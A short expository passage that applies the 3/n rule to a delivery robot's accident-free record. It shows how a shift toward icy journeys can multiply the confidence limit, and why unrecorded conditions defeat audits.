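Suppose a delivery robot completes 10,000 journeys without an accident, 100 of them on ice. By the 3/n rule, its accident rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In winter, 20% of its journeys are on ice. In the worst case that fits the record, all accidents happen on ice, where the same rule gives a limit of 3% because the robot has made only 100 journeys there. The limit for winter is therefore 20% of 3%, or 60 in 10,000, which is 20 times the original limit.

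The engineers can make this correction only if somebody recorded which journeys were icy. If nobody thought the surface mattered, an auditor would find no sign of the problem in the records. Nobody can check whether a condition has changed if it is missing from the records, and the same is true of a variable missing from a model.

As long as ice stays as common as it was, the original limit covers even hazards that nobody thought about, as limits based on counting usually do. It loses this advantage when conditions change, whereas a proof that covers both dry and icy roads would remain valid however often the roads froze.
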